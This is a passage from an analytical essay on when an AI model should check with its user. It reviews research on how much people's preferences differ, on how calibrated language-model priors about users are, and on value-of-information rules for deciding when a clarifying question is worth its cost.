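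How many people have opposite tastes depends on who is judging and what they judge. When 129 university students in Japan and China rated 2,345 of the LAPIS artworks, far fewer had tastes opposite to the majority's. The smaller sample did not explain the difference, but culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale might. Higashi warns against treating the LAPIS figures as fixed for a whole population. An assistant that learned the distribution from one group could therefore be miscalibrated for another, even on the same question.

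The students also rated fashion and landscape images. Those who went against the majority's direction in art were no more likely to do so in the other two domains, although how closely a person followed the majority overall carried over somewhat. Demographic facts also helped little. In the London Set, the model's summary of a person's taste accounted for 71% of the variation in preference for male over female faces. But when the same summary was used to predict which of four groups a rater belonged to, defined by sex and sexual orientation, it was right only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This fits the finding that most stable differences are specific to the question. An assistant that learns that a user is unusual in one respect, or which group she belongs to, may still know little about her next decision.

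### Preferences over AI responses

The evidence for personal differences is weaker when people compare responses from AI systems. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score an assistant's possible responses during training. They represent each user's preferences as a shared direction plus a personal deviation, much like m + u, and the deviation can be large enough to reverse the shared direction. They applied the method to two datasets of people's choices between responses. PRISM has about 1,500 people, and from Community Alignment they took 200 users with a median of 225 comparisons each.

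The shared direction improved predictions of which response a user would choose, but the personal deviations did not reliably improve them further. Removing the deviations from the Community Alignment model changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The deviations did not help even for users with more than 200 comparisons. For new users with only five comparisons, fitting a personal deviation lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points.

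Eldagla and colleagues checked that their method could find personal preferences by creating artificial users with conflicting tastes. Each user's own direction predicted 91% of her choices, while a single shared direction predicted 52%. The method also recovered opposing preferences that they planted in the real PRISM data. It is therefore unlikely to have missed strong, consistent reversals of this kind. But the planted preferences took a form that the method could represent, and the authors say that weaker or differently encoded ones may exist. The model predicted only about 67% of users' choices in Community Alignment, and noise or personal taste might explain the rest.

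Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found stable differences between people in the PRISM data. They related 29,347 ratings from 1,396 people to features of the responses, such as length and formatting. People generally rated longer responses higher. The average weight on length was 0.23 on the paper's scale, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If these weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people would prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar responses. That percentage is inferred from the two figures and may be wrong, because a second method that relies on fewer assumptions estimated the variation too imprecisely to rule out zero variation.

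Participants' written comments give some evidence that these differences are real. Chen and colleagues used automatic rules to identify requests about length, and found that 7% of participants asked for a shorter response at least once and 24% for a longer one, though the rules missed roughly four out of five such requests. People who asked for shorter answers in other conversations also gave length less weight in their ratings.

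Information about a particular person still did little to help predict her choices. The most useful personal information improved accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved it by 1.11. One reason is that the median participant had only six conversations. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of her conversations, the two sets of estimates were almost uncorrelated (0.02 on average). Their simulations gave similarly low correlations even when people had stable differences of the estimated size. An assistant can therefore have good evidence that users differ but almost none about how a particular user differs.

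Agreement also depends on how close the options are. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers compared 60 pairs of AI-written short stories of similar quality. Their agreement was 0.07, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In an earlier study with the same rubric, readers reached about 0.72 on stories that varied more in quality. With so few readers, all from one university, some of the difference may be noise. But the model of Δ predicts the same pattern, because more people prefer the other option as one option's average advantage shrinks.

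### Basic values

People seem to agree more about general values. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) examined three sets of survey data, the largest from 84,887 people in 62 countries, to see how much value priorities vary between countries and how far people within a country share them. They found more consensus than disagreement on value priorities across countries.

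Knowing a new user's country is still informative. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) uses World Values Survey answers to compare groups that differ in one demographic trait. Its measure of difference is zero when two groups have identical distributions of answers. Groups from different countries differed by 0.478 on average, compared with 0.27 to 0.29 for age, education and income, and 0.21 for gender.

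These comparisons between groups don't show how much people vary within a group. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, criticise the usual practice of describing a culture by the values of its average member. They propose using the distribution of individuals' values instead, which an assistant also needs to calculate Δ.

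Differences between individuals also last. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* follows people in a German panel survey from 1990, when the participants averaged about 21 years old. For openness to change, conservation and self-enhancement, the correlations between scores in successive waves ranged from 0.43 to 0.72. A person who valued conservation more than her peers in one wave tended to do so in the next, though people's relative positions shifted considerably.

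Agreement about general values doesn't necessarily settle a particular decision, because two users can both want a helpful answer but disagree about whether a long one is helpful. PRISM participants rated the importance of various qualities in an AI system from 0 to 100. Being helpful and relevant averaged 90 and being factual and informative averaged 89, with fairly little disagreement. Reflecting the user's own values or culture averaged 54, and opinions varied much more. Chen and colleagues found that the relative importance people gave to these qualities did not predict how much weight they gave to length.

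### From ratings to an assistant's decisions

None of these studies measured what users gained or lost when an assistant acted for them, so applying their results to deference is an inference. The simplest way to apply them is to treat a person's weight on a feature as her payoff from getting more of that feature. If the weights are also normally distributed, we can use the formula for Δ.

| Default | Average weight divided by spread | Share who prefer the opposite | Δ as a share of the average gain |
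|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative over abstract art (LAPIS) | 0.62 | 27% | 26% |
| Longer over shorter AI responses (PRISM) | 1.35 | 9% | 3% |

On these assumptions, an assistant choosing pictures for people's homes would have far more reason to check with each user than one deciding how long its answers should be. Both figures would change with a different group of people, and the second depends on an uncertain estimate of how much users vary.

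A population prior seems most reliable when one option is better in every respect people care about, or when the question is very general, such as whether an answer should be factual. It is less reliable for art, for closely matched options and for choices that trade one good thing against another. The shared folder involves such a trade-off. Few people want clutter, but they differ in how much risk they will take to get rid of it. They also differ in their circumstances, which a survey of attitudes to old files would miss, so the survey could underestimate how often deletion is the wrong choice.

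Rating scales also limit how strongly a person can object. On a scale from 0 to 100, the 1% of users in the earlier example who lost something irreplaceable could rate the deletion no lower than 0, the same score someone might give a font she strongly dislikes. The survey would record how many people objected, but not how much they stood to lose.

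## What a text-trained model believes about a person it has not met

People differ enough on some questions that an assistant would do well to check with them, but it can act on those differences only if its beliefs reflect them. It needs estimates of the average preference and of how widely people vary around it. It also needs a degree of confidence about the particular user, because that confidence determines the Δ it calculates.

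A calibrated model's confidence follows from the average and the spread. When both are 1, as in the earlier example, the model should give a 16% chance that a new user wants her duplicates kept. But a language model answers each prompt separately, so its answers can be inconsistent. It might correctly estimate that 16% of people would keep the duplicates, then give a 99% probability that this user would not. A developer who tested only the model's estimates of public opinion would miss the problem.

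### Why repeated answers don't measure doubt

A developer might try to measure a model's uncertainty by asking the same question 100 times and counting how often each answer appears. The answers can vary because the software picks each word at random, using probabilities that the model computes. A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are. The amount of variation doesn't have to match how much people differ, or how much the model knows about one of them.

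In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30% probability. It chose A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls.

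They found the same gap with real opinions. They gave the model short descriptions of people and asked how each person would answer questions from American surveys. When they repeated this 50 times for a sample of person-question pairs, 57% of the pairs produced the same answer every time. Asking the model directly for the distribution of opinion, instead of pooling the answers of 100 simulated people, reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.22, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. Raising the temperature would not have solved the problem, because in some of their tests, recovering a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the maximum setting was 2.

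A model that gives the same answer 50 times may still contain information that many people disagree with that answer. Variation between answers can be just as misleading, since it may come from the random choice of words rather than doubt about the user.

### From the price of an hour to a prior

In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) examined a model's best guess about a new user separately from its stated confidence. Their method turns a language model's general knowledge into a prior, which the user's later choices can correct.

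One of the datasets Arcanjo and colleagues use comes from a survey of Swiss travellers, who chose between the train, a car and Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed underground line. The prompt describes the choice and a traveller, such as a woman aged 39 to 54 who commutes in second class and pays her own fare. The language model estimates how many francs she would pay to save an hour, and how much extra she would pay to take the train or the car instead of Swissmetro if all three took the same time and cost the same. The researchers ask for amounts of money because the weights in a choice model have no natural units, so a language model has little basis for guessing them directly.

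Suppose the model answers that she would pay 30 francs to save an hour and has no preference between the train and Swissmetro. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Each minute is then worth half a franc to her. If Swissmetro is 60 minutes faster and costs 20 francs more, it is worth 10 francs more to her overall. The method divides this by the standard deviation of costs in the survey. If that is 40 francs, Swissmetro has an advantage of 0.25. A standard choice model, the multinomial logit, converts the advantage into a probability. With only these two options,

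P(Swissmetro) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.25)) ≈ 56%.

The probability is well below 100% because the formula allows for influences on her choice that time and cost don't capture.

The model's answers set the centre of a normal distribution over the traveller's weights. Arcanjo and colleagues set the standard deviation themselves, at 1 for every weight. If travel times in the example have a standard deviation of 60 minutes, the initial estimate of the value of an hour of her time is 30 francs, give or take about 40. Each choice she makes then updates the distribution by Bayes' rule. If she takes the slower, cheaper train, the estimated value of her time falls.

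They compared this prior with an uninformed one, which has the same width but is centred on zero, and with a hierarchical choice model. To fit a hierarchical model, researchers ask many people to make several choices each, then estimate each person's weights together with the distribution those weights come from. This is the two-level model extended to several preferences at once, and the distribution's mean corresponds to m and its covariance to τ². Because everyone makes several choices, the fit can separate lasting differences between people from inconsistency in one person's choices.

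### A good start, worth a small survey

Arcanjo and colleagues used seven datasets and kept 100 people from each for testing. The table shows how often each prior correctly predicted a person's choices before it was given any of them. The last column shows how many people had to be surveyed before the hierarchical model beat the language model's prior on log-loss, a score that penalises giving a low probability to what the person chose.

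| Dataset | Uninformed | Language model, task only | Language model, with facts about the user | Hierarchical model, with the same facts | Worth in surveyed people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss travel | 25.8% | 55.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% | 10 |
| London travel | 21.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% | 78.3% | 18 |
| Cars, US | 33.6% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 64.1% | 7 |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 50.1% | 6 |
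| Electric cars | 48.5% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 66.0% | 18 |
| Beer | 35.1% | 40.6% | 48.2% | 54.0% | 38 |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 74.5% | 12 |

With facts about the user, the language model's prior was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than the uninformed prior, depending on the dataset. The two largest gains somewhat overstate the improvement, because the uninformed prior did worse than chance on both travel datasets. Measured by accuracy rather than log-loss, the language model's prior was worth at most about six surveyed people on every dataset except beer.

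Most of the benefit came from information about the task. On four of the seven datasets, the model was more accurate when it was given no facts about the user, although the difference was statistically significant only for credit cards. Facts about the user clearly helped on the two travel datasets and the beer dataset. In the London data, these facts included whether someone had a driving licence or free public transport.

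The language model's average was also less accurate than the survey's. When Arcanjo and colleagues gave their prior the covariance from the hierarchical model, its accuracy before any choices were observed changed by no more than 2 points, so nearly all of its disadvantage came from a misplaced centre. Once a survey had 25 people, its average matched or beat the language model's in log-loss on every dataset. In these tests, the prior's centre was useful, but a few dozen people answering the right questions could improve on it. Both sides of the argument about deference tend to assume instead that training on text gives an assistant a sharp and accurate prior.

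A stronger model might come closer. Arcanjo and colleagues ran their main tests on Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in a compressed form and with its reasoning mode turned off. They also tried seven other open models of similar or smaller size on three datasets, where accuracy was mostly similar, but they did not test the largest commercial models.

### Stated ranges that were too narrow

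Arcanjo and colleagues chose the prior's width themselves because the widths they got from the model did not work. On the Swiss travel data, which they used to develop the method, they asked the model for a plausible range for each quantity and converted it into a standard deviation. They also tried asking the model eight separate times per person and using the spread of the answers.

| Width of the prior | Accuracy before any choice | Log-loss before any choice | Log-loss after six choices |
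|---|---|---|---|
| Model's stated ranges | 66.5% | 0.883 | 0.842 |
| Stated ranges, 4 times wider | 65.7% | 0.908 | 0.703 |
| Stated ranges, 16 times wider | 54.7% | 0.975 | 0.618 |
| Spread of eight answers | 70.1% | 0.821 | 0.765 |
| Fixed standard deviation of 1 | 62.5% | 0.853 | 0.624 |

Lower log-loss is better. With the model's own ranges, the prior made good first predictions but learned very little from the user's choices. The ranges had to be about 16 times wider before it learned as fast as the prior with the fixed width. In the earlier example, this would be like getting a standard deviation of 2.5 francs an hour from the model when the useful figure was 40. The eight answers also varied too little to learn from, and Arcanjo and colleagues attribute that variation to randomness in how the model generates text.

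The stated ranges were clearly too narrow to reflect how much information the model lacked about a traveller. The factor of 16 does not mean that people differ 16 times as much as the model estimated, because a wide prior also lets a user's choices correct a misplaced average. The factor therefore reflects errors in the average as well as the spread. Ranges eight times wider did almost as well after six choices, with a log-loss of 0.634. The result comes from one model on one dataset.

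The table also shows why a developer could overlook this. The two narrowest priors had the highest accuracy before the user had made any choices. Overconfidence does little harm to a first guess if the prior's centre is reasonable, and an overconfident prior may even score better on a test of first guesses alone. Such a test would not measure the incentive to defer.

Models also give overconfident numbers on subjects other than preferences. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports that, in situations where a model should have been uncertain, it expressed certainty 14% of the time when it stated its confidence in words, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% when it gave a number.

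### Models of particular people

Other researchers give a model much more information about a person and ask it to answer as that person would, which they call a digital twin. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies with people from the Twin-2K-500 survey, covering 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article. The researchers built each twin by giving GPT-4.1 one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions.

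| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's, and random answers score 0.629. The correlation measures how well the model predicts which people will give higher answers to a question. Detailed information about a person improved the correlation but barely changed the accuracy. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only demographics might answer 3 for both. A full twin might answer 3 and 5, which ranks the two correctly but is still off by 1 for each person.

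The twins' answers were also closer to those the same model gave with no information about the person (an average distance of 0.175) than to the real person's (0.252). They were closest to those it gave from demographics alone (0.132). The highest correlation in any version, including those built on newer models, was 0.23.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found a similar pattern with several newer open models. The correlation across people on a single question was usually below 0.30, while the correlation across questions for a single person was medium to large. A model can do well on the second measure by knowing which answers are generally popular, so a high score may show only that it estimates the average well. The twins also predicted personality answers much better from closely related questions than from demographics.

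In the mega-study, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The model may still have estimated the spread correctly, because a forecaster who knows little about individuals should make similar predictions for all of them. If her predictions have a correlation of 0.20 with the truth, she minimises her squared error by giving them a fifth of the human spread. Narrow predictions become a mistake when a developer treats them as a simulated population, or when the model is too confident in each one. The same caution applies to the narrow predictions in *Item-Mean Surrogates*.

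In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle unusual people. They gave GPT-4 and three smaller models the Facebook posts of 125 users and asked them to complete a personality questionnaire as each user. For openness, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 on a five-point scale when it answered one question at a time, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a large reference population. But two of the smaller models had an average error of 0.47 without seeing any posts.

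If scores are normally distributed, guessing the average for everyone produces about 29% less error than drawing randomly from the same distribution, and it requires no knowledge of the individual. GPT-4's error on openness was about 0.2 for the quarter of users with the highest scores and about 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest, a large difference that is not visible in its overall average. Many of the models' other predictions stayed near the population average or the model's default answers, especially for people with extreme traits, and giving the models more of a user's posts did not reliably improve them.

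The sample was small and the models are now old. The pattern still matters for deference, because the users with the most to gain from a chance to object are often unusual, and the models often predicted unusual people worst.

### Whether training narrows the range of opinion

A base model is a model that has only learned to predict text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further. They usually start with supervised tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training follows, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

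Preference training can in theory exaggerate a majority, as *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) argues. In the usual formulation, the model maximises a reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If the model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, and a share p of people prefer the first, its final odds of giving the first are

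(p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

With p = 0.6 and β = 1, the model gives the majority's answer 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds of that answer rise to 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives it 98% of the time. The model may still have information about the other 40% that its usual answers don't show.

Preference training may not be the main cause. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) tested one family of models after each stage of training. The models read short descriptions of the backgrounds and values of real people in twelve countries, then predicted how those people had answered six questions from the World Values Survey.

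| Stage of training | Spread of answers relative to people | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After supervised tuning | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| After preference training | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.60 | 50.6% |

Supervised tuning removed about half the spread, and preference training restored a little. Ziaei then trained the preference-tuned model on answers to other questions from the same survey, which raised its accuracy to 57.9% but reduced its spread to 0.50. A higher temperature again made almost no difference.

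Jang and colleagues found that preference training did add to the problem in another family, OLMo-2. They measured how far the distribution of a model's repeated answers was from the one the prompt asked for. The average error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after the final stage. But preference training can't be the only cause, because they also found a large gap between the base and tuned versions of a Mistral model whose developers describe only supervised tuning.

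These results come from models that answer for one simulated person at a time, and as Jang and colleagues showed, such answers can hide what a model has learned. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by asking tuned models what percentage of people would choose each answer. It compared 13 base models with their tuned versions on questions from 20 datasets. Tuning improved the scores by up to 40 points out of 100 on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and on the most divisive questions the tuned models did worse than the base models.

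Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning directly raised scores by 6.5 points, probably because the models followed instructions better, but lowered them by 1.7 points by making answers less varied. Larger models generally did better, and the overall effect of tuning on them was positive. Tuning therefore seems to help least on questions where an assistant has most reason to be unsure about its user.

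Describing a person in the prompt doesn't necessarily restore the variety missing from a model's answers. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) reports that ordinary prompts tended to produce a single viewpoint even when the demographic descriptions differed. Asking the model to generate a range of claims before answering made its answers more varied, but the improvement was not consistent across tasks.

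The loss also varied between countries. Ziaei's most accurate model kept 70% to 87% of the human spread in Western, industrialised and wealthy democracies, but only 11% in Nigeria.

### How a narrow prior removes the incentive to defer

An assistant may fail to defer because it doesn't act on its own uncertainty. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, on simulated conversations in which a user's earlier preference had become doubtful. For example, a user who once said she liked savoury food might mention that she had been exploring local bakeries. In such cases, human judges preferred a reply that simply acted on the old preference only 8.5% of the time, but 59% of the models' replies mainly did so. The models picked a suitable reply 82% of the time when choosing from four prepared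 ones, but only 37% of the replies they wrote themselves were suitable.

Even an assistant that acts on its beliefs will fail to defer if they are too narrow. In the example where the average and the spread are both 1, letting the user decide is worth 0.083. If the assistant bases its beliefs about the population on simulated answers with 0.59 times the true spread, as they had after supervised tuning in Ziaei's tests, it will value the user's decision at only 0.011. If asking reduces the user's benefit by 0.02, the assistant will then delete the files without asking, although asking would leave her 0.063 better off on average.

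The size of the error would depend on who the user is. If the assistant's picture kept 80% of the true spread, as Ziaei's most accurate model roughly did for Western countries, it would value the decision at about 0.04 and still ask. If it kept 11%, as that model did for Nigeria, the value would be practically zero and the assistant would never ask. But if Nigerian users differ from one another as much as Western users do, they have just as much to gain from being asked.

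## When a question to the user is worth its cost

When an assistant asks a question, the user has to read it, think about it and reply, and the work waits until she does. An assistant that checked every detail would soon be tiresome, even if each answer helped a little, so it has to weigh how much an answer would help against the effort and delay of asking.

### The asking rule

Suppose the assistant must choose between A, deleting the duplicates, and B, keeping them. A share p of users want A and the rest want B. The user gains 1 from the right choice, loses L from the wrong one, and loses c, in the same units, from being asked a question, which she answers truthfully. Since p is above one half, A is the better default.

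If the assistant simply goes ahead with A, the average result is p − (1 − p)L. If it asks first, it always makes the right choice, and the result is 1 − c. The difference between the two is

(1 − c) − [p − (1 − p)L] = (1 − p)(1 + L) − c,

so the assistant should ask when

c < (1 − p)(1 + L).

The first factor on the right is the chance that the default is wrong. The second is the user's loss from a wrong default, which includes both L and the 1 she would otherwise have gained. Their product is the question's *value of information*, the expected improvement in the decision before subtracting the burden of asking. Here it equals Δ, because a truthful answer has the same effect as letting her decide.

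| Share who want A (p) | Loss from a wrong choice (L) | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 2.10 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 0.21 |

A sharper prior lowers the value of a question, while higher stakes raise it. Moving from 90% to 99% confidence divides that value by ten, and raising the loss from a wrong guess from 1 to 20 multiplies it by 10.5. The two changes almost cancel, so an assistant that is 99% sure what the user wants done with files that have no backup has slightly more reason to ask than one that is 90% sure which font the user wants. If asking carries a loss of 0.05, the assistant should stop asking once it is 97.5% sure when the stakes are low, or 99.8% sure when they are high.

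If 10% of users really do want their duplicates kept, only information about this user can justify taking p above 0.90.

The figure of 2.10 assumes that the assistant must choose A or B. Going ahead with A in that row has an average value of −1.1, so an assistant that could drop the task, for a value of 0, would do so. A question would then be worth at most 1.

Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that the user's answer is reliable. If she misreads the question and gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, an assistant that follows her answer is right 99% of the time. An assistant that was already 99% sure therefore gains nothing by asking, however high the stakes. The second is that the answer is used only once. If the same choice will come up ten times and her preference is stable, a question worth 0.02 on a single occasion is worth 0.20 in total, so asking can be justified for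 a recurring choice even when it would not be for a single task.

### Why reducing uncertainty is the wrong goal

Many systems that ask questions do so to reduce their uncertainty about the user, and stop when it is low enough. They usually measure this uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit for an even split between two possibilities, 0.47 bits for a 90/10 split, 0.08 bits for a 99/1 split, and 0 when the answer is certain. Entropy depends on p but not on L, so a system that ranked the four cases above by entropy would put the font ahead of the irreplaceable files, although the question about the files is worth slightly more.

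*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses entropy to produce training data for a model that learns when to ask. Several language models answer the same request, and software groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. For every dataset, a score of 0.45 or more marks the request as needing clarification. Another model separately judges whether the request lacks essential information, and a further model settles any disagreement. The method then picks the candidate question with the highest *information gain*, meaning the one whose simulated answer lowers the entropy most. The formulas contain no term for the harm a wrong answer would do. Models that share a narrow idea of what people want may also agree about a request on which real users differ.

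A question is useless if no answer to it would change what the assistant does, even if the answer is informative. In the shared folder, the assistant might ask whether the user made the copies herself. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, the answer carries one bit of information, but the question is worth nothing because the assistant would delete the duplicates either way. Suppose it instead asks whether she needs to keep any of them, and only 1% of users do. That answer carries about a twelfth as much information on average, but with L = 20 the question is worth 0.21 because a "yes" would stop the deletion.

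A question has value only if at least one possible answer would change the assistant's decision, so a question that bears directly on what the user wants can still have no value. Suppose that 90% of users want the duplicates deleted, and that learning this user's occupation would either raise the probability that she does to 95% or lower it to 85%. The assistant would know more about her, but with L = 1 it would delete the duplicates in either case.

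*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more. The paper defines the value of a question as the best result the assistant can expect once it has the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the best result it can expect now.

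### Other people's preferences as a guide to what to ask

Researchers were using this idea with a population prior long before language models. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied it to prenatal testing. The tests detect chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, but they raise the risk of miscarriage. Clinicians had often applied one set of values to everyone and recommended testing to all women over 35. In the paper's decision model, the best choice depended heavily on how each woman felt about the two risks.

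The model had 108 possible outcomes, far too many to ask about one by one. Chajewska and colleagues used the preferences of 51 pregnant women from an earlier study to estimate how the value of each outcome varied between women, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. This distribution was the program's prior for a new patient.

Each question offered her a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. If the gamble gave a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, and she preferred the certain outcome, that outcome's value to her was above 0.7. A conventional interview repeats the question with different odds until she is indifferent, then starts again with the next outcome. For each question, the program instead chose the outcome and odds with the highest value of information. It stopped asking when its current recommendation had a low enough expected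 loss compared with the best choice for her.

Chajewska and colleagues estimated the prior from four-fifths of the women and tested the program on the rest, with a looser and a stricter stopping threshold. The ranges below cover different ages.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Highest number of questions | 16 | 16 |
| Average loss | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
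| Largest loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

Data from about 40 other women let the program skip almost all of the questions it might have asked. It still had to ask some, and it used the data to identify which of a new patient's preferences were both uncertain and relevant to the decision. The largest losses show that a low average can hide a bad result for an individual patient. However, the program usually overestimated the loss, which made it more likely to ask too many questions than too few.

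The gambles it chose were also usually far from the patient's point of indifference, which people find easier to answer questions about than gambles close to it. An earlier method for the same problem, from *Utility elicitation as a classification problem* (1998), matched each new person to a cluster of previous people and needed many more questions.

The program could leave so much out because good decisions seldom depend on everything a person wants. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, a paper on planning such questions in sequence, notes that a user's feelings about an outcome are irrelevant to a decision if the outcome can't happen. Even relevant information isn't worth collecting if the burden of collecting it outweighs the benefit.

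### REVOIR: simulating the answer before asking

The prenatal program used a fixed list of outcomes, but a request in ordinary language doesn't include one. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) use a language model to supply the outcomes. Their method, REVOIR, treats the conversation as an assistance game and needs no extra training.

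Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a 1947 film that was remade in 1994. REVOIR first has the model propose several things she might mean (five, in the question-answering tests) and score how well each fits the conversation, then converts the scores into probabilities. The model then drafts an answer and rates how well it would serve a user with each of these intents. The value of acting now is the average of these ratings, weighted by the probabilities, minus a penalty for having to read the answer.

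Next, the model writes five candidate questions. For each one, it simulates the reply of a user with each intent, updates the probabilities, drafts a new answer and rates it. REVOIR asks the best question only if the expected result, minus the user's effort in reading and answering the question, is better than that of acting now. In an invented example, the model gives the 1947 film a probability of 60% and the remake 40%. Naming only the 1947 actor is then worth 0.6 and a perfect answer after a question is worth 1, so the question is worth 0.4, which matches the asking rule with p = 0.6 and L = 0.

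Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that this calculation reduces to information gain when the payoff is the logarithm of the probability the assistant gave to the true intent and there is no penalty for asking. Information gain would suit an assistant whose only job was to guess what the user meant. They also built a version of REVOIR that uses information gain as its goal, which lets them compare the two goals with everything else unchanged.

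The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. One language model simulated the user, and another scored the answers from 0 to 1. Messages over a word limit incurred a penalty that grew with their length. The table shows results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, when its first answer ended the conversation.

| Method | Average questions asked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 |
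| Ask until entropy is low | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| Ordinary prompting (ReAct) | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| Information gain, largest word limit | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| REVOIR, smallest word limit | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, largest word limit | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| ReAct, best of 20 samples | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| Model given the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 |

With the smallest word limit, REVOIR matched the best-informed version of the information-gain method while asking about a fifth as many questions. The differences in score are small. Generating 20 responses and selecting among them scored slightly higher than REVOIR on this model, but processed more than three times as much text. On the larger GPT-5.4-mini, the methods based on uncertainty came close to REVOIR's score but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

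The second test, ADAPT, involved cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects. Each simulated user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, and the score was the share of these preferences that the assistant satisfied. REVOIR satisfied 59% for users whose profiles it had seen and 56% for new ones. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions in these tasks satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also beat a policy of always asking by about 6 points.

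REVOIR's advantage came partly from a population prior, since its prompt in the runs above included other users' preferences. Without these examples, it satisfied 49.5% of new users' preferences, roughly the same as always asking, but with about an eleventh of the questions. The examples therefore added 6.5 percentage points for new users, even though REVOIR could also ask them questions.

These users were all simulated. In a small check on the first task, nine people read recorded conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user on 72 of 89 conversations, but accepted 10 of the 18 answers that it had rejected. Real users may therefore be easier to please, which would make some questions less valuable than they seemed. REVOIR still performed fairly well when the simulated user dismissed a fifth of its requests with replies such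 as "just go with your best guess".

REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, as the prenatal program did. Suppose deleting the duplicates is a mistake only if a colleague's spreadsheet links to them and she still uses it. Each condition has an independent 30% chance of being true, and L is 1. After a "yes" to either question alone, the chance of a mistake is still only 30%, so the assistant would delete the files anyway and neither question seems worth asking. But knowing both answers would prevent a mistake in 9% of cases, for a gain of 0.18 that a one-step method would miss.

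Some evidence suggests that the approach carries over to real people. Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small model on simulated requests with details removed, rewarding it for the share of missing details it recovered. In 456 sessions, 76 people used assistants to recreate reference images. The trained assistant helped them produce closer matches than the untrained one, with fewer questions and in less time. But the participants were copying a given picture, so their goals were more definite than many users' goals.

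### When it is better to act and be corrected

The asking rule assumes that a mistake is final. Often the user can fix it, for example by restoring a file from the bin. Let r be the total cost to her of noticing an unwanted result and correcting it. Acting first then has an average value of 1 − (1 − p)r, and asking first still has a value of 1 − c. The assistant should ask first only when

c < (1 − p)r.

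Asking first takes every user's time, but it saves a correction only for those who didn't want the default. If 90% of users want the default, asking is worthwhile only if a correction is more than ten times as much trouble as a question. If 99% want it, a correction has to be more than a hundred times as much trouble.

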